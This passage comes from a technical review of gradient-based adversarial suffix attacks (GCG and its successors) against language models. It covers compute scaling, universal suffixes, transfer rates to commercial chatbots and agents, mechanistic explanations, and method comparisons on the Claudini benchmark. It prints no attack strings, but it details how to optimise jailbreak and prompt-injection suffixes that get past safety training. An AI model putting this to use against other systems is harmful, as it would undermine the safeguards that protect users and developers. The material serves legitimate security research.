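|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 20 tokens | 512 | 25.6 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | over 99% |
| 20 + 20 tokens | 128 | 6.4 | 7.2 × 10¹³ | 80% |
| 40 + 40 tokens | 1,024 | 25.6 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 55% |
| 40 + 40 tokens | 512 | 12.8 | 5.7 × 10¹⁴ | 33% |
| 40 + 40 tokens | 128 | 3.2 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 10% |

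Doubling the lengths of both the suffix and the target doubles the computation for each candidate, because the model processes twice as many tokens. Keeping 25.6 tries per suffix position also requires twice as many candidates, so each step takes four times as much computation. The increase is smaller when the rest of the prompt is long. With 60 tokens of template and request, each candidate grows from 100 tokens to 140, and the step takes 2.8 times as much computation.

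The number of steps may also have to grow. GCG changes at most one token per step, so 500 steps allow an average of 25 changes per position in a 20-token suffix but only 12.5 in a 40-token one. Doubling both the steps and the candidates would take eight times the original computation, or 5.6 times with the template's 60 extra tokens. Keeping 512 candidates and doubling only the steps would take less, four times the original computation without the template, and would still give each position as many tries over the whole run as in the shorter attack.

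Even then, the longer attack is less likely to succeed if good swaps are rarer. In the table, a step with 1,024 candidates has only a 55% chance of improving the 40-token attack, although each position gets as many tries as in the standard 20-token attack. This may also be why the suffixes in the digit grid seemed to grow faster than the targets. If the search budget doesn't keep up with the length, each extra suffix token helps less than it could.

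In the table, a small search width also appears to hurt more when the target is long. Cutting the candidates from 512 to 128 lowers the chance of an improvement from over 99% to 80% for the short target, but from 33% to 10% for the long one. A narrow search could therefore look nearly as good as a wide one in a test on short targets, and that test would be a poor guide to how it would do on long ones. Choosing the position first, as Hayase and colleagues do in one variant, should reduce the effect, because only the first round of measurements has to grow with the suffix.

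An attacker who doesn't need an exact text can avoid most of this computation by choosing a short target, such as an affirmative opening. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to try to make a model write extremely long replies. It uses GCG to force a short phrase of self-doubt at the start, along with other changes to the loss that encourage the model to keep reasoning.

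## How is one string made to work on many requests and models?

To find a suffix that works on many requests, GCG adds up the loss for each request and looks for swaps that lower the total. The total can also include losses from several models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used this method with 25 requests and found strings that worked on most new requests to the same model, and often on commercial chatbots not used in the search. In later studies, strings also often worked on new requests. Transfer to other models is much less reliable. In 2026, strings found on a small open model worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

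### Algorithm 2

Zou and colleagues call the procedure Algorithm 2. Each request keeps its own target, such as "Sure, here is a poem about rain" or "Sure, here is a list of rivers", and the requests share only the suffix. The search starts with one active request and repeats these steps:

1. For each active request, compute the gradient at every suffix position and clip it to a length of one.
2. Add up the clipped gradients, and shortlist the k best tokens at each position.
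3. Draw B candidates from the shortlists, as in the ordinary attack.
4. Measure every candidate on every active request, and adopt the one with the lowest total loss.
5. If the new suffix succeeds on all the active requests, activate the next one.

With c active requests, step 4 chooses the candidate

$$b^* = \arg\min_b \sum_{j=1}^{c} \mathcal{L}_j\left(x^{(j)} \,\|\, p^{(b)}\right)$$

where $x^{(j)}$ is request j, $p^{(b)}$ is candidate suffix b and the bars mean that one follows the other.

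Clipping prevents a single request with a large gradient from determining which tokens make the shortlist. In an example with one position and two possible tokens, P and Q, the poem request has gradient entries of −40 for P and −30 for Q, while the rivers request has +3 and −4. The plain sums are −37 and −34, so P ranks first, even though its positive entry suggests it would hurt the rivers request. The poem gradient has a length of 50 and the rivers gradient a length of 5. Clipping scales both to length 1, which makes the entries −0.8 and −0.6 for the poem and +0.6 and −0.8 for the rivers. The sums are then −0.2 for P and −1.4 for Q, so Q ranks first.

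The losses in step 4 have no such limit, so a request with a very high loss still adds a lot to the total. If one candidate has losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 5.0 on three requests and another has 1.8 on all three, their totals are 6.0 and 5.4. The search adopts the second because its total is lower, even though the first is sure to produce two of the three openings and the second may produce none.

Zou and colleagues found that adding requests gradually worked better than starting with all of them, probably because a swap that helps one request can hurt another, just as a swap can help some tokens of a long target and hurt others. The total loss for 25 openings is in effect the loss for one target of a few hundred tokens. GCG seldom forces a model to produce even 25 tokens of a news headline, but it presumably succeeds here because the openings have so much in common. A swap that makes agreement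 more likely helps with all of them, and the model can copy the rest of each opening from the request.

The gradual approach can stall. If the search never finds a string that works on all of the first five requests, for example, it never adds the other 20. The order of the requests could therefore affect the result.

### Why the models should share a tokeniser

To search on several models at once, the attacker also adds up their gradients and losses. The gradients have one entry for each token in the vocabulary, and adding them makes sense only if entry 500 stands for the same token in every model. With different tokenisers, the positions may not match either, because the same text could be 20 tokens long for one model and 23 for another.

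Zou and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched tokenisers by searching on Vicuna and Guanaco, open chat models descended from Meta's Llama that use its tokeniser. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, wanted to combine Llama 2 with Gemma and Starling, two other families of open models, but had to leave those combinations out because the tokenisers differed.

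Only the gradient step requires the models to share a tokeniser. Any model can compute the loss for a candidate string supplied as text, so a search that doesn't add up gradients across models can use models with different tokenisers.

### From 25 requests to 100 new ones

Zou and colleagues ran Algorithm 2 on one model at a time with 25 AdvBench behaviours, then tried the resulting string on 100 others. On Vicuna-7B, the string succeeded on all 25 behaviours from the search and on 98% of the new ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 88% and 84%. On the new behaviours, AutoPrompt also reached 98% with Vicuna but only 35% with Llama 2.

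Oddly, the shared string did better on Llama 2 than strings made for individual behaviours, which had succeeded only 56% of the time. The search for the shared string did use about 25 times as much computation. But AutoPrompt's success rate fell from 45% to 35% with the joint search. All 100 results for GCG also depend on one string from one run, so they are weak evidence of what a typical run would produce. When Meade and colleagues ran their joint search three times on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, two of the three strings drew no harmful answers from either model.

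A string found using only one request can still work on others. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each from a single AdvBench behaviour, and tested them on 741 instructions, using a classifier to judge the replies. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

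A joint search does not always produce a better string than separate searches. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared one joint run on ten requests with ten separate runs, which together take about the same computation, and made the comparison three times on each of three models. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, at least one of the separate strings beat the joint string every time. On Llama 3.1 8B this happened twice, and on Gemma 2 2B never. An attacker would have to test the ten strings to find the best one, but testing takes little computation compared with the search.

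Strings also seem to generalise well to new topics on some models. Meade and colleagues optimised strings on 25 AdvBench requests and tested them on four models whose developers had used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. The strings worked better on 25 unseen AdvBench requests than on the original ones. They worked nearly as well on three other collections, including one about controversial topics, and less well on a fourth. But all the requests were similar in length, so it isn't clear how well the strings would work on longer ones.

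### Transfer to commercial models in 2023

For their transfer tests, Zou and colleagues optimized two strings on Vicuna 7B and 13B, and a third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco. They then tried the strings on 388 new behaviours. The table shows the share of behaviours on which each attack succeeded.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
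| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna strings | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco string | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three strings joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the four strings above | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

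The last row, which people usually quote, combines the results of four strings and counts a behaviour as a success if at least one of them worked. On GPT-4, the best single string succeeded 34.5% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the four together. The test was more lenient for PaLM-2, a Google model, because Zou and colleagues checked eight sampled replies for each string, giving each behaviour up to 32 chances to count as a success. For GPT and Claude, they checked one reply per string.

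The attempts also tended to fail on the same behaviours. If the three GPT-4 strings with known success rates had failed independently, at least one of them would have worked on 65% of the behaviours. The actual figure was 46.9%, even with the fourth string included, so some behaviours must have been hard for every string.

Joining the strings made the attack much more effective on GPT-3.5 but less effective on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the longer input and responded with a request for clarification.

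Zou and colleagues suspect that the attack did well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, making it partly a copy of the target. They propose testing this with similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. In one of their comparisons, which partly tests the idea, strings found on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a set of black-box models. The explanation predicts that these strings would work especially well against Claude, but an average doesn't show whether they did. Claude's chat website also seemed to filter some requests before the model saw them, which may partly explain the attack's low success rates against Claude.

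### More steps can make transfer worse

During the run on all four open models, Zou and colleagues tracked the loss on those models and the string's success on black-box ones. In the first half of the run, the loss fell steeply and success on the black-box models rose. In the second half, success declined even though the loss was still falling slightly.

Zou and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting. Early swaps probably exploit something that many models share, while later ones gain a little more by exploiting quirks of the four source models. The loss keeps falling even as this happens, so an attacker needs to test the string on another model to know when to stop.

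The strings in the transfer table were the ones with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so stopping earlier might have given higher transfer rates. One run isn't enough to establish where the turning point usually lies, but it does mean that a larger search budget, which normally helps against the model under attack, can make a string less effective on other models.

### Exact strings don't transfer

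Transfer is much harder when the goal is to make the model produce an exact string. Hayase and colleagues optimised prompts to do this on one open model, then tried them on another. The success rate was zero for all four pairs they tested: Vicuna 13B to Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 7B to Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B to Mistral 7B, and Vicuna 7B to Gemma 2 2B.

An attack that seeks compliance still succeeds if another model agrees in slightly different words, but one that seeks an exact output fails if a single token is wrong. Hayase and colleagues point to the same pattern in attacks on image classifiers, where making a second model give one chosen wrong label out of 1,000 is much harder than making it give any wrong label.

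Hayase and colleagues made Vicuna 7B output many exact strings when they could measure its loss during the search, so the failure isn't a sign that the target models are robust to exact-string attacks.

### The dispute over transfer

Meade and colleagues tested the transfer claim on 13 open models. They optimised strings on three of the combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco that Zou and colleagues had used, with three runs for each. They then measured how much each string raised the rate of harmful replies compared with the plain request, using Llama-Guard, an open classifier, to identify harmful replies. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero, even though the strings were tested on the same 25 requests used to optimise them.

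In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade and colleagues dispute the idea that GCG reliably produces strings that work on most models. "Universal" in the title means across models, not across requests. The study does not contradict the 2023 measurements. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Meade and colleagues link the difference to how developers had trained the models. The most resistant ones had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies. To see whether fine-tuning alone could match this, they trained the base version of Llama 2 to imitate the chat version's replies. On five sets of plain harmful requests, the copy gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time, almost as rarely as the original. But GCG broke it within a few steps. Because both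 models start from the same base, this is good evidence that learning to refuse differs from learning to resist these strings.

The evidence about transfer *from* well-defended models is weaker. Many of those searches reached the 24-hour limit without finding a string that worked on the source model, and a string that fails there is a poor test of transfer.

In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) made suffixes for 100 AdvBench requests on each of five models and tried them on all five, with GPT-4 as the judge.

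| Source of the suffixes | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 45% | 34% | 0% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 4% | 44% | 40% | 24% |
| Vicuna 7B | 10% | 1% | 34% | 0% | 91% |

Whether a suffix transfers seems to depend more on the target model than on the model it was found on. No suffix from another model worked on Llama 2, while at least a third of those from each source model worked on Mistral. The figures count any requests that Mistral or Vicuna would have answered without a suffix, so they may overstate transfer to those two.

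Suffixes may transfer better when they come from models that are harder to attack. Suffixes from Llama 2 did best on three of the four other models and nearly best on Vicuna. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in two smaller models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B, the harder of the two to attack, transferred to Qwen2.5 3B much better than Qwen's suffixes transferred to Llama.

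### Newer commercial models

GCG strings have had little effect on commercial models from 2025. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied a slightly different problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user never asked for. They placed GCG tokens around the instruction and used software to check whether the agent had carried it out. They optimised some strings for one task and others for 18 tasks at once, all on Qwen3-4B. For the transfer test, they kept only task pairs where the strings had worked at least sometimes on that model.

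| Target | Strings for one task | Strings for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings for many tasks did worse on the source model but better on the larger Qwen models, as one would expect if variety in the search reduces overfitting. But the success rates within the Qwen family may partly be due to the instruction itself, without any GCG tokens. In one of the four task areas, the instruction alone worked about a quarter of the time on Qwen3-4B, and the transfer test doesn't include its rate on the larger models.

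For ordinary harmful requests, Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, allowed 15 tries per request and counted a success if any try worked. They gave plain requests the same 15 tries, which is a much fairer comparison than a single attempt. On GPT-3.5, transferred GCG strings succeeded on 99% of requests, against 56% for plain requests. On GPT-4o, the rates were 15% and 7%. On Claude Sonnet 4, they were 2% and 5%, a difference of three requests out of 100, which could easily be chance.

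So GPT-3.5, where the 2023 results were most striking, is still easy to attack this way. It was also unusually easy to begin with, since repeated attempts alone succeeded on more than half the requests.

### Why some strings generalise

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that universal strings lie close to their target texts in embedding space, and hypothesized that the model treats the apparent gibberish as text with a similar meaning. Later work looks deeper in the model, especially at the template tokens between the suffix and the reply.

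Information moves between tokens through attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked the closing template tokens from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the attacks then failed, although the reply could still draw on the suffix directly. In another test, they copied the attention output at those template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones with the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

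They then measured how much of the attention output at the last template token came from the suffix. In Gemma 2 2B, suffixes that contributed a larger share also worked on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 in the layer they studied most closely. The correlation held even among attacks that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of attacks succeeding.

Weakening the strongest 1% of these attention links while the model was running cut attack success from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models. Scores on general tests fell by at most about two points. Together with the blocking test, this is strong evidence that the attack depends on this route through the model, though the correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the difference between strings unexplained.

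Ball and colleagues looked for the difference in how the suffix affects the model's tendency to refuse. They used the refusal direction, which is the average internal activity on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the model's activity on a harmless request tends to cause a refusal. For each of four models, they generated 100 suffixes per request for 100 requests and tried them on the other requests.

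The best predictor of whether a suffix would work on a new request was usually how far it pushed the model's internal activity away from the refusal direction. In Qwen2.5 3B, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 21, with the other measured features held constant. In Llama 3.2 1B, it multiplied them by only about 3. In Vicuna, the push mattered less than how strongly the request itself activated the refusal direction. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success in every model, which may be why a suffix sometimes fails on the request it was made for but works on unrelated ones.

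But when Ball and colleagues changed the loss to favour a larger push, success on Llama 3.2 rose only from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, and stronger settings lowered it below 1.4%. A large push may be partly a sign that a suffix works, rather than something an attacker can add to make it work.

The two accounts fit together. When a suffix dominates the last template tokens, the harmful request has less influence there, so the model's activity at those tokens looks less like its activity on a request it should refuse.

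Neither account explains transfer between models. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similar models share the same weaknesses by comparing the models' internal activity on the same harmful prompts. Within three model families, GCG transfer was much higher between more similar models, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, more similar models had slightly less transfer, with a correlation of −0.34.

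Wertheizer and colleagues nevertheless built a defence on the idea by training a model so that its activity on harmful prompts became less like another model's. This cut the success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral from 36% to 1.1%. But the training also moved the activity directly towards refusal, so the result doesn't show that dissimilarity alone protects a model.

### Does the string have to come at the end?

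GCG usually puts its tokens after the request, mostly by convention. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found in a small trial on 50 harmful prompts with Llama 2 that the end of the prompt was never the position with the lowest loss.

Eddoubi and colleagues compared suffixes with prefixes, which come before the request. Prefixes succeeded more often on Qwen2.5 (60% against 45%), but suffixes succeeded more often on Mistral (94% against 71%) and slightly more often on the other three models.

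Eddoubi and colleagues also moved each finished string to the other end of the request and counted a success if either version worked. For suffixes made on Llama 2 and tried on Vicuna, this raised the success rate from 24% to 73%. They conclude that tests with a fixed position underestimate the danger. Allowing a second attempt can't lower the success rate, but a gain of 49 points is too large to dismiss for that reason.

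The attack's success may not depend much on the string's content, though. Prefixes from the four other models all succeeded on Vicuna at nearly the same rate, between 48% and 54%. The rates would probably vary more if the particular tokens mattered much. Perhaps almost any odd text in front of the request has this effect on Vicuna, which a test with random tokens could check.

Prefixes also complicate the attention account. Eddoubi and colleagues found that in successful prefix attacks, the model's attention stayed mostly on the request in most layers, while successful suffixes drew more attention in the later layers. This doesn't directly conflict with the findings of Ben-Tov and colleagues, who studied attention from the closing template tokens rather than from the target tokens. The request tokens can attend to a prefix, but not to a suffix, because they come after the prefix. A prefix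 can therefore change how the model represents the request before the template tokens attend to either one.

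## Which changes to the search give more for the same computation?

Most published improvements to GCG look much smaller when every method gets the same computation. In the largest comparison of this kind, tuning GCG's settings helped about as much as switching to its best untuned successor. AI agents then developed methods that did considerably better than either, mostly by combining parts of existing ones.

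Some later methods change how the search filters candidates, as probe sampling does, or how it stores them, as buffers do. Others change the gradient or the number and position of the tokens replaced in each step, and some don't swap tokens at all.

### Smoothing the gradient

GCG builds its shortlists from the latest gradient alone. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, use a running average of the gradients from all steps so far:

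$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the new gradient and μ sets how slowly the average changes. With μ at 0.6, the newest gradient has weight 0.4, the one before it 0.24 and the one before that 0.144. Setting μ to 0 gives ordinary GCG. The method, called MAC, adds almost no computation and still chooses the candidate with the lowest exact loss.

For a single request, the benefit was small. In 20-step runs with 256 candidates per step, success on Vicuna rose from 75.0% to 76.6% at the best setting. A small gain makes sense because the older gradients were computed for suffixes that the search has since changed.

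Averaging gradients should help more when one suffix has to work on many requests. Zhang and Wei's version updates the suffix after each request, so the latest gradient reflects only one request, while the average also reflects earlier ones. In this test, success rose from 38.1% with GCG to 48.6% with MAC. But the standard deviation across five runs was 9 points for GCG and 15 for MAC, so the difference could easily be chance. Zhang and Wei also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

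### Changing several tokens at once

GCG measures 512 swaps and uses only one, even if several would have helped. In *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) merge the seven best swaps one after another. The first candidate contains only the best swap, the next contains the best two, and so on up to all seven. The search also measures these candidates and keeps the best.

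Suppose the loss is 3.0 and the three best swaps, at different positions, would lower it to 2.5, 2.7 and 2.8. Making the best two together might lower it to 2.3, while making all three might give 2.6 because the third interferes with the others. The search then makes the best two swaps, whereas GCG would make only the best one and reach 2.5. The extra measurements add only about 1.4% to the computation of a standard step.

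Jia and colleagues call their full method I-GCG, a name that Li et al. also use for a different method. The full version reached 100% success on Llama 2, but it also changed the wording of the target and started each search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. Their tests on 50 AdvBench requests show what each change did by itself:

| Change to GCG | Success on Llama 2 | Average steps |
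|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 510 |
| Merged swaps | 72% | 418 |
| New target wording | 82% | 955 |
| Start from an easier request's suffix | 68% | 64 |
| All three | 100% | 55 |

Merging swaps cut the number of steps by only 18%. Most of the speedup came from the better starting suffix, and the 64 steps don't include the search that found it.

MAGIC, the method Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) present in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, also changes several tokens at once, but it selects the positions before testing any candidates. It replaces tokens only at positions where the current token's gradient entry is positive. If there are j such positions, each candidate changes about √j of them, so with nine such positions, each candidate would have about three new tokens.

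The rule comes from observing 1,000 steps of GCG, in which the winning swap usually replaced a token whose entry was positive. The formula for a swap's estimated effect also partly supports the rule. It subtracts the current token's entry from the new token's, so a high current entry makes every replacement at that position look better. But zero has no special meaning in the formula, and a fixed cut-off can exclude good positions. In the earlier example with the suffix B D F, the current entries were 0.1, −0.9 and 0.5. MAGIC would have ignored the second position and missed the swap that cut the loss to 2.5.

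On the same 50-request test, with 512 candidates and up to 1,000 steps, MAGIC raised success on Llama 2 from 54% to 74% and cut the average number of steps from 510 to 334. Each step took 8.9 seconds with either method, so MAGIC was about 1.5 times as fast.

A change that helps plain GCG can evidently hurt a modified version. When Li and colleagues combined the merged swaps with the new target wording, success was 62%, compared with 82% for the new wording alone. Combining MAGIC's update with the new wording gave 64%. The tests used only 50 requests, so the exact figures are uncertain.

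### Searching between the tokens

GBDA and PEZ, the continuous methods in the 2023 comparison, failed badly. Three newer methods also start from blends of tokens but gradually turn them into real ones.

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) gives each suffix position a weight for every token in the vocabulary. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. After each gradient step, the method restores these conditions by subtracting the same amount from every weight and setting any negative result to zero. If a step leaves three tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The third token no longer contributes, though a later step can bring it back.

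A second adjustment pushes the weights away from even mixtures. In one example on the Falcon model, both adjustments together reduced the options at each position from about 65,000 tokens to 10. At every step, the method, called PGD, also picks the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on the resulting text and saves the best result so far.

Geisler and colleagues found that most of the improvement over GBDA came from the basic choice of weights. The average loss was 0.092 without the second adjustment or a variable-length suffix and 0.078 with both, a difference within the margin of error.

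Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, use similar weights but tie the number of tokens in each blend to the attack's progress. If the model currently gets w of the target tokens wrong, each position may blend at most

$$S = e^{w}$$

tokens. With ten wrong tokens, that allows about 22,000 tokens per position, which is hardly a restriction. With three wrong it allows about 20, and with none wrong only one, so the suffix has become real text. The method, called ADC, runs 16 random starts side by side for up to 5,000 steps.

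On 520 AdvBench behaviours, with a classifier as judge, ADC succeeded 96.2% of the time on Llama 2, against 53.8% for GCG. According to Hu and colleagues, ADC used at most 93% of GCG's computation. ADC was worse than GCG at forcing exact strings on Llama 2 (32.6% against 41.3%), but better on two other models. They noticed that ADC slows down when the loss is low, and built a version that runs eight starts and then 100 steps of GCG. This hybrid forced 75.4% of the exact strings on Llama 2 with two thirds of GCG's budget, which suggests that continuous steps are good at getting near a solution and swaps are good at finishing the search.

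The 93% figure assumes that a backward pass takes as much computation as a forward pass. Hu and colleagues count it this way because the attack needs no gradients for the model's weights. The usual FLOPs formula counts a backward pass as two forward passes, which would put ADC at about 124% of GCG's budget.

Soft-GCG, the continuous method by Cakar and colleagues, keeps a score $\phi_i$ for every token at position i and turns the scores into weights:

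$$\tilde{s}_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\phi_i + n_i}{\tau}\right)$$

The random noise $n_i$ keeps the search from settling too early. The temperature τ starts high, which spreads the weight over many tokens. It falls during the run until nearly all the weight is on one token. GBDA uses the same kind of noisy weights, so the falling temperature is the main novelty.

### The Claudini benchmark

Each of these papers used its own requests, judges and budgets, but *Claudini* tests 33 methods on the same task. The attacker must get the model to write ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, using a 15-token suffix with nothing else in the prompt. Each method gets 10¹⁷ FLOPs per target, which is enough for about 550 standard GCG steps on a 7-billion-parameter model because the prompts are so short.

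The benchmark covers five models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives the mean loss across them for the methods most relevant to this section. A dash means the paper lists no tuned result.

| Method | Main idea | Default settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG (Li et al.), gradient scaling only | Reweights the gradient inside the model | 3.23 | 2.97 |
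| TAO | Scores a swap's direction and length separately | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| I-GCG (Li et al.) | Reweights the gradient inside the model | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | Averages gradients over steps | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| Jia et al., merged swaps only | Merges the best swaps | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| GCG | | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| PGD | Continuous weights | 4.44 | – |
| ADC | Continuous weights | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| MAGIC | Selects positions by gradient sign | 5.18 | 4.56 |
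| AutoPrompt | Chooses one position in advance | 9.24 | – |
| GBDA | Continuous weights | 11.01 | – |

These losses are almost certainly averages per token, although the paper defines the loss as a sum. A model guessing at random among 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.4 per token, or 104 for the whole target, and even the weakest methods scored only 13 to 15 on Llama 2. A mean of 4.43 per token adds up to about 44 for the whole target, a probability of around 10⁻¹⁹. GCG usually came nowhere near making the model produce the string, which fits its failure on random tokens in earlier tests. The ranking shows how far each method lowered the loss within the budget, but it is little guide to how often an attack would succeed.

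AutoPrompt's score confirms that, at equal computation, fixing the position in advance makes the search much worse when the target is an exact string. In the 2023 comparison, GBDA and PEZ had less than a tenth of GCG's computation, which might have explained their weak results. The benchmark gave them equal budgets, and they still finished far behind, at 11.01 and 11.21.

When few swaps help, a random group of them will usually include a harmful one, which fits the results for changing several tokens at once. Jia et al. merge only swaps that have already done well individually, and their method beat GCG. MAGIC changes several tokens at random and did worse. ACG, which also changes several positions at once, scored 6.43.

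The ranking isn't very precise. Standard deviations for a single model were often between 1 and 2, so a gap of 0.2 between neighbouring methods means little. The best method also depends on the model. ADC had the lowest loss on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.27, but its loss on Qwen was 8.62, higher than GCG's 7.62.

### What random targets leave out

Random strings test only the search, so *Claudini* removes the parts of each method meant to defeat refusals. These include rewards from a judge model, penalties for refusal phrases and extra weight on the first word of the reply. PGD, for example, normally gives the first target token five times the weight of the others. The paper warns that a method with a poor rank isn't necessarily weak, because it may depend on features that don't help with random strings.

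The best published results for ADC and MAGIC were for making a model comply with a request. An affirmative opening is much easier to force than ten random tokens, and more of the possible token swaps may help, so changing several tokens blindly could work better there. The benchmark is good evidence about token forcing but weaker evidence about compliance, which is what most attackers care about.

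The FLOPs formula in *Claudini* also puts the continuous methods at a small disadvantage, because it assigns about a third more FLOPs to an ADC step than the count by Hu and colleagues does. A third more steps would probably lower the losses of ADC and PGD somewhat.

### Do the speed claims hold up?

Geisler and colleagues report that PGD matches GCG's results up to ten times as fast. In the benchmark, however, the two perform about equally with the same computation, with mean losses of 4.44 and 4.43.

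Geisler and colleagues' figures suggest that better use of the hardware explains little of PGD's speed advantage over GCG, although they ran PGD on 25 prompts in parallel and divided the time among them. On Vicuna, PGD completed 28.2 steps per second and GCG, with 256 candidates, completed 0.3, or about 94 PGD steps for each GCG step. By the FLOPs formula, one GCG step of that size takes as much computation as 65 PGD steps, so PGD performed only about one and a half times as many FLOPs per second.

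Tuning is a more likely cause. Geisler and colleagues tried 128 combinations of settings for PGD and report no tuning for GCG. The choice of task and models must also matter, because the tenfold figure is the upper end of results on Vicuna and two versions of Falcon. All three models are easier to attack than Llama 2. On Vicuna, PGD succeeded 87% of the time after 60 seconds and GCG 83%, with success judged by checking responses for refusal phrases.

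Soft-GCG's 33-fold speed-up is harder to check because the method isn't in the benchmark. Cakar and colleagues got the figure from the 81-minute and 2.5-minute runs described earlier, with 2,000 steps each. In 500-step runs the ratio was about 43. If GCG used 128 candidates, as in their smaller tests, each of its steps would take about 44 times as much computation as a Soft-GCG step, and running both methods for the same number of steps would produce roughly the reported speed-up. The speed-up is a real saving only if Soft-GCG makes as much progress per step as GCG.

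The evidence that these changes give more for the same computation is weak. Cakar and colleagues made only one suffix per configuration and counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. In another of the paper's experiments, that test counted 39% of Llama 2's replies to harmful requests as successes even with no suffix, while two classifiers found no harmful replies. With GCG suffixes from 200-step runs, the success rate was 76% by the refusal-phrase test and 0% by both classifiers. GBDA's poor rank is another reason for caution, although the falling temperature may fix some of its problems.

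### How much does tuning explain?

Later papers usually compare a new method, using settings its developers chose carefully, against GCG with its original 2023 settings. To see how much this matters, *Claudini* tuned 25 of the methods on Qwen-2.5-7B, giving each 100 trials with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next settings. The paper then tested the 12 best configurations on new targets and all five models.

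Tuning cut GCG's mean loss from 4.43 to 3.26, close to the 3.23 of the best untuned method. The tuning used only Qwen, but it also lowered the loss on every other model. On Llama 2, for instance, the loss fell from 4.15 to 3.05. A paper that reports a gain of this size over untuned GCG has therefore not shown that its new idea caused the gain.

But the successors improve with tuning too. I-GCG (Li et al.) fell to 2.51 and MAC to 2.74, both clearly below tuned GCG, so these two methods seem to improve on GCG in ways that tuning its settings can't. The merged swaps of Jia et al. reached 3.20, so nearly all of their advantage over GCG disappeared once both methods were tuned.

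Tuning ADC on one model can make it worse on another. Its loss fell from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen but rose from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama 2. Hu and colleagues had already found the method sensitive to its settings. Turning off momentum, which carries each step's direction into the next, cut the success rate on Llama 2 from 96.2% to 4.0%. Fixing the blend at three tokens per position gave success rates of 98.5% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama 2.

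Even on Qwen, Optuna partly overfit the small set of targets used for tuning. The loss on those targets kept falling after the loss on new ones had stopped improving.

### What the AI agents built

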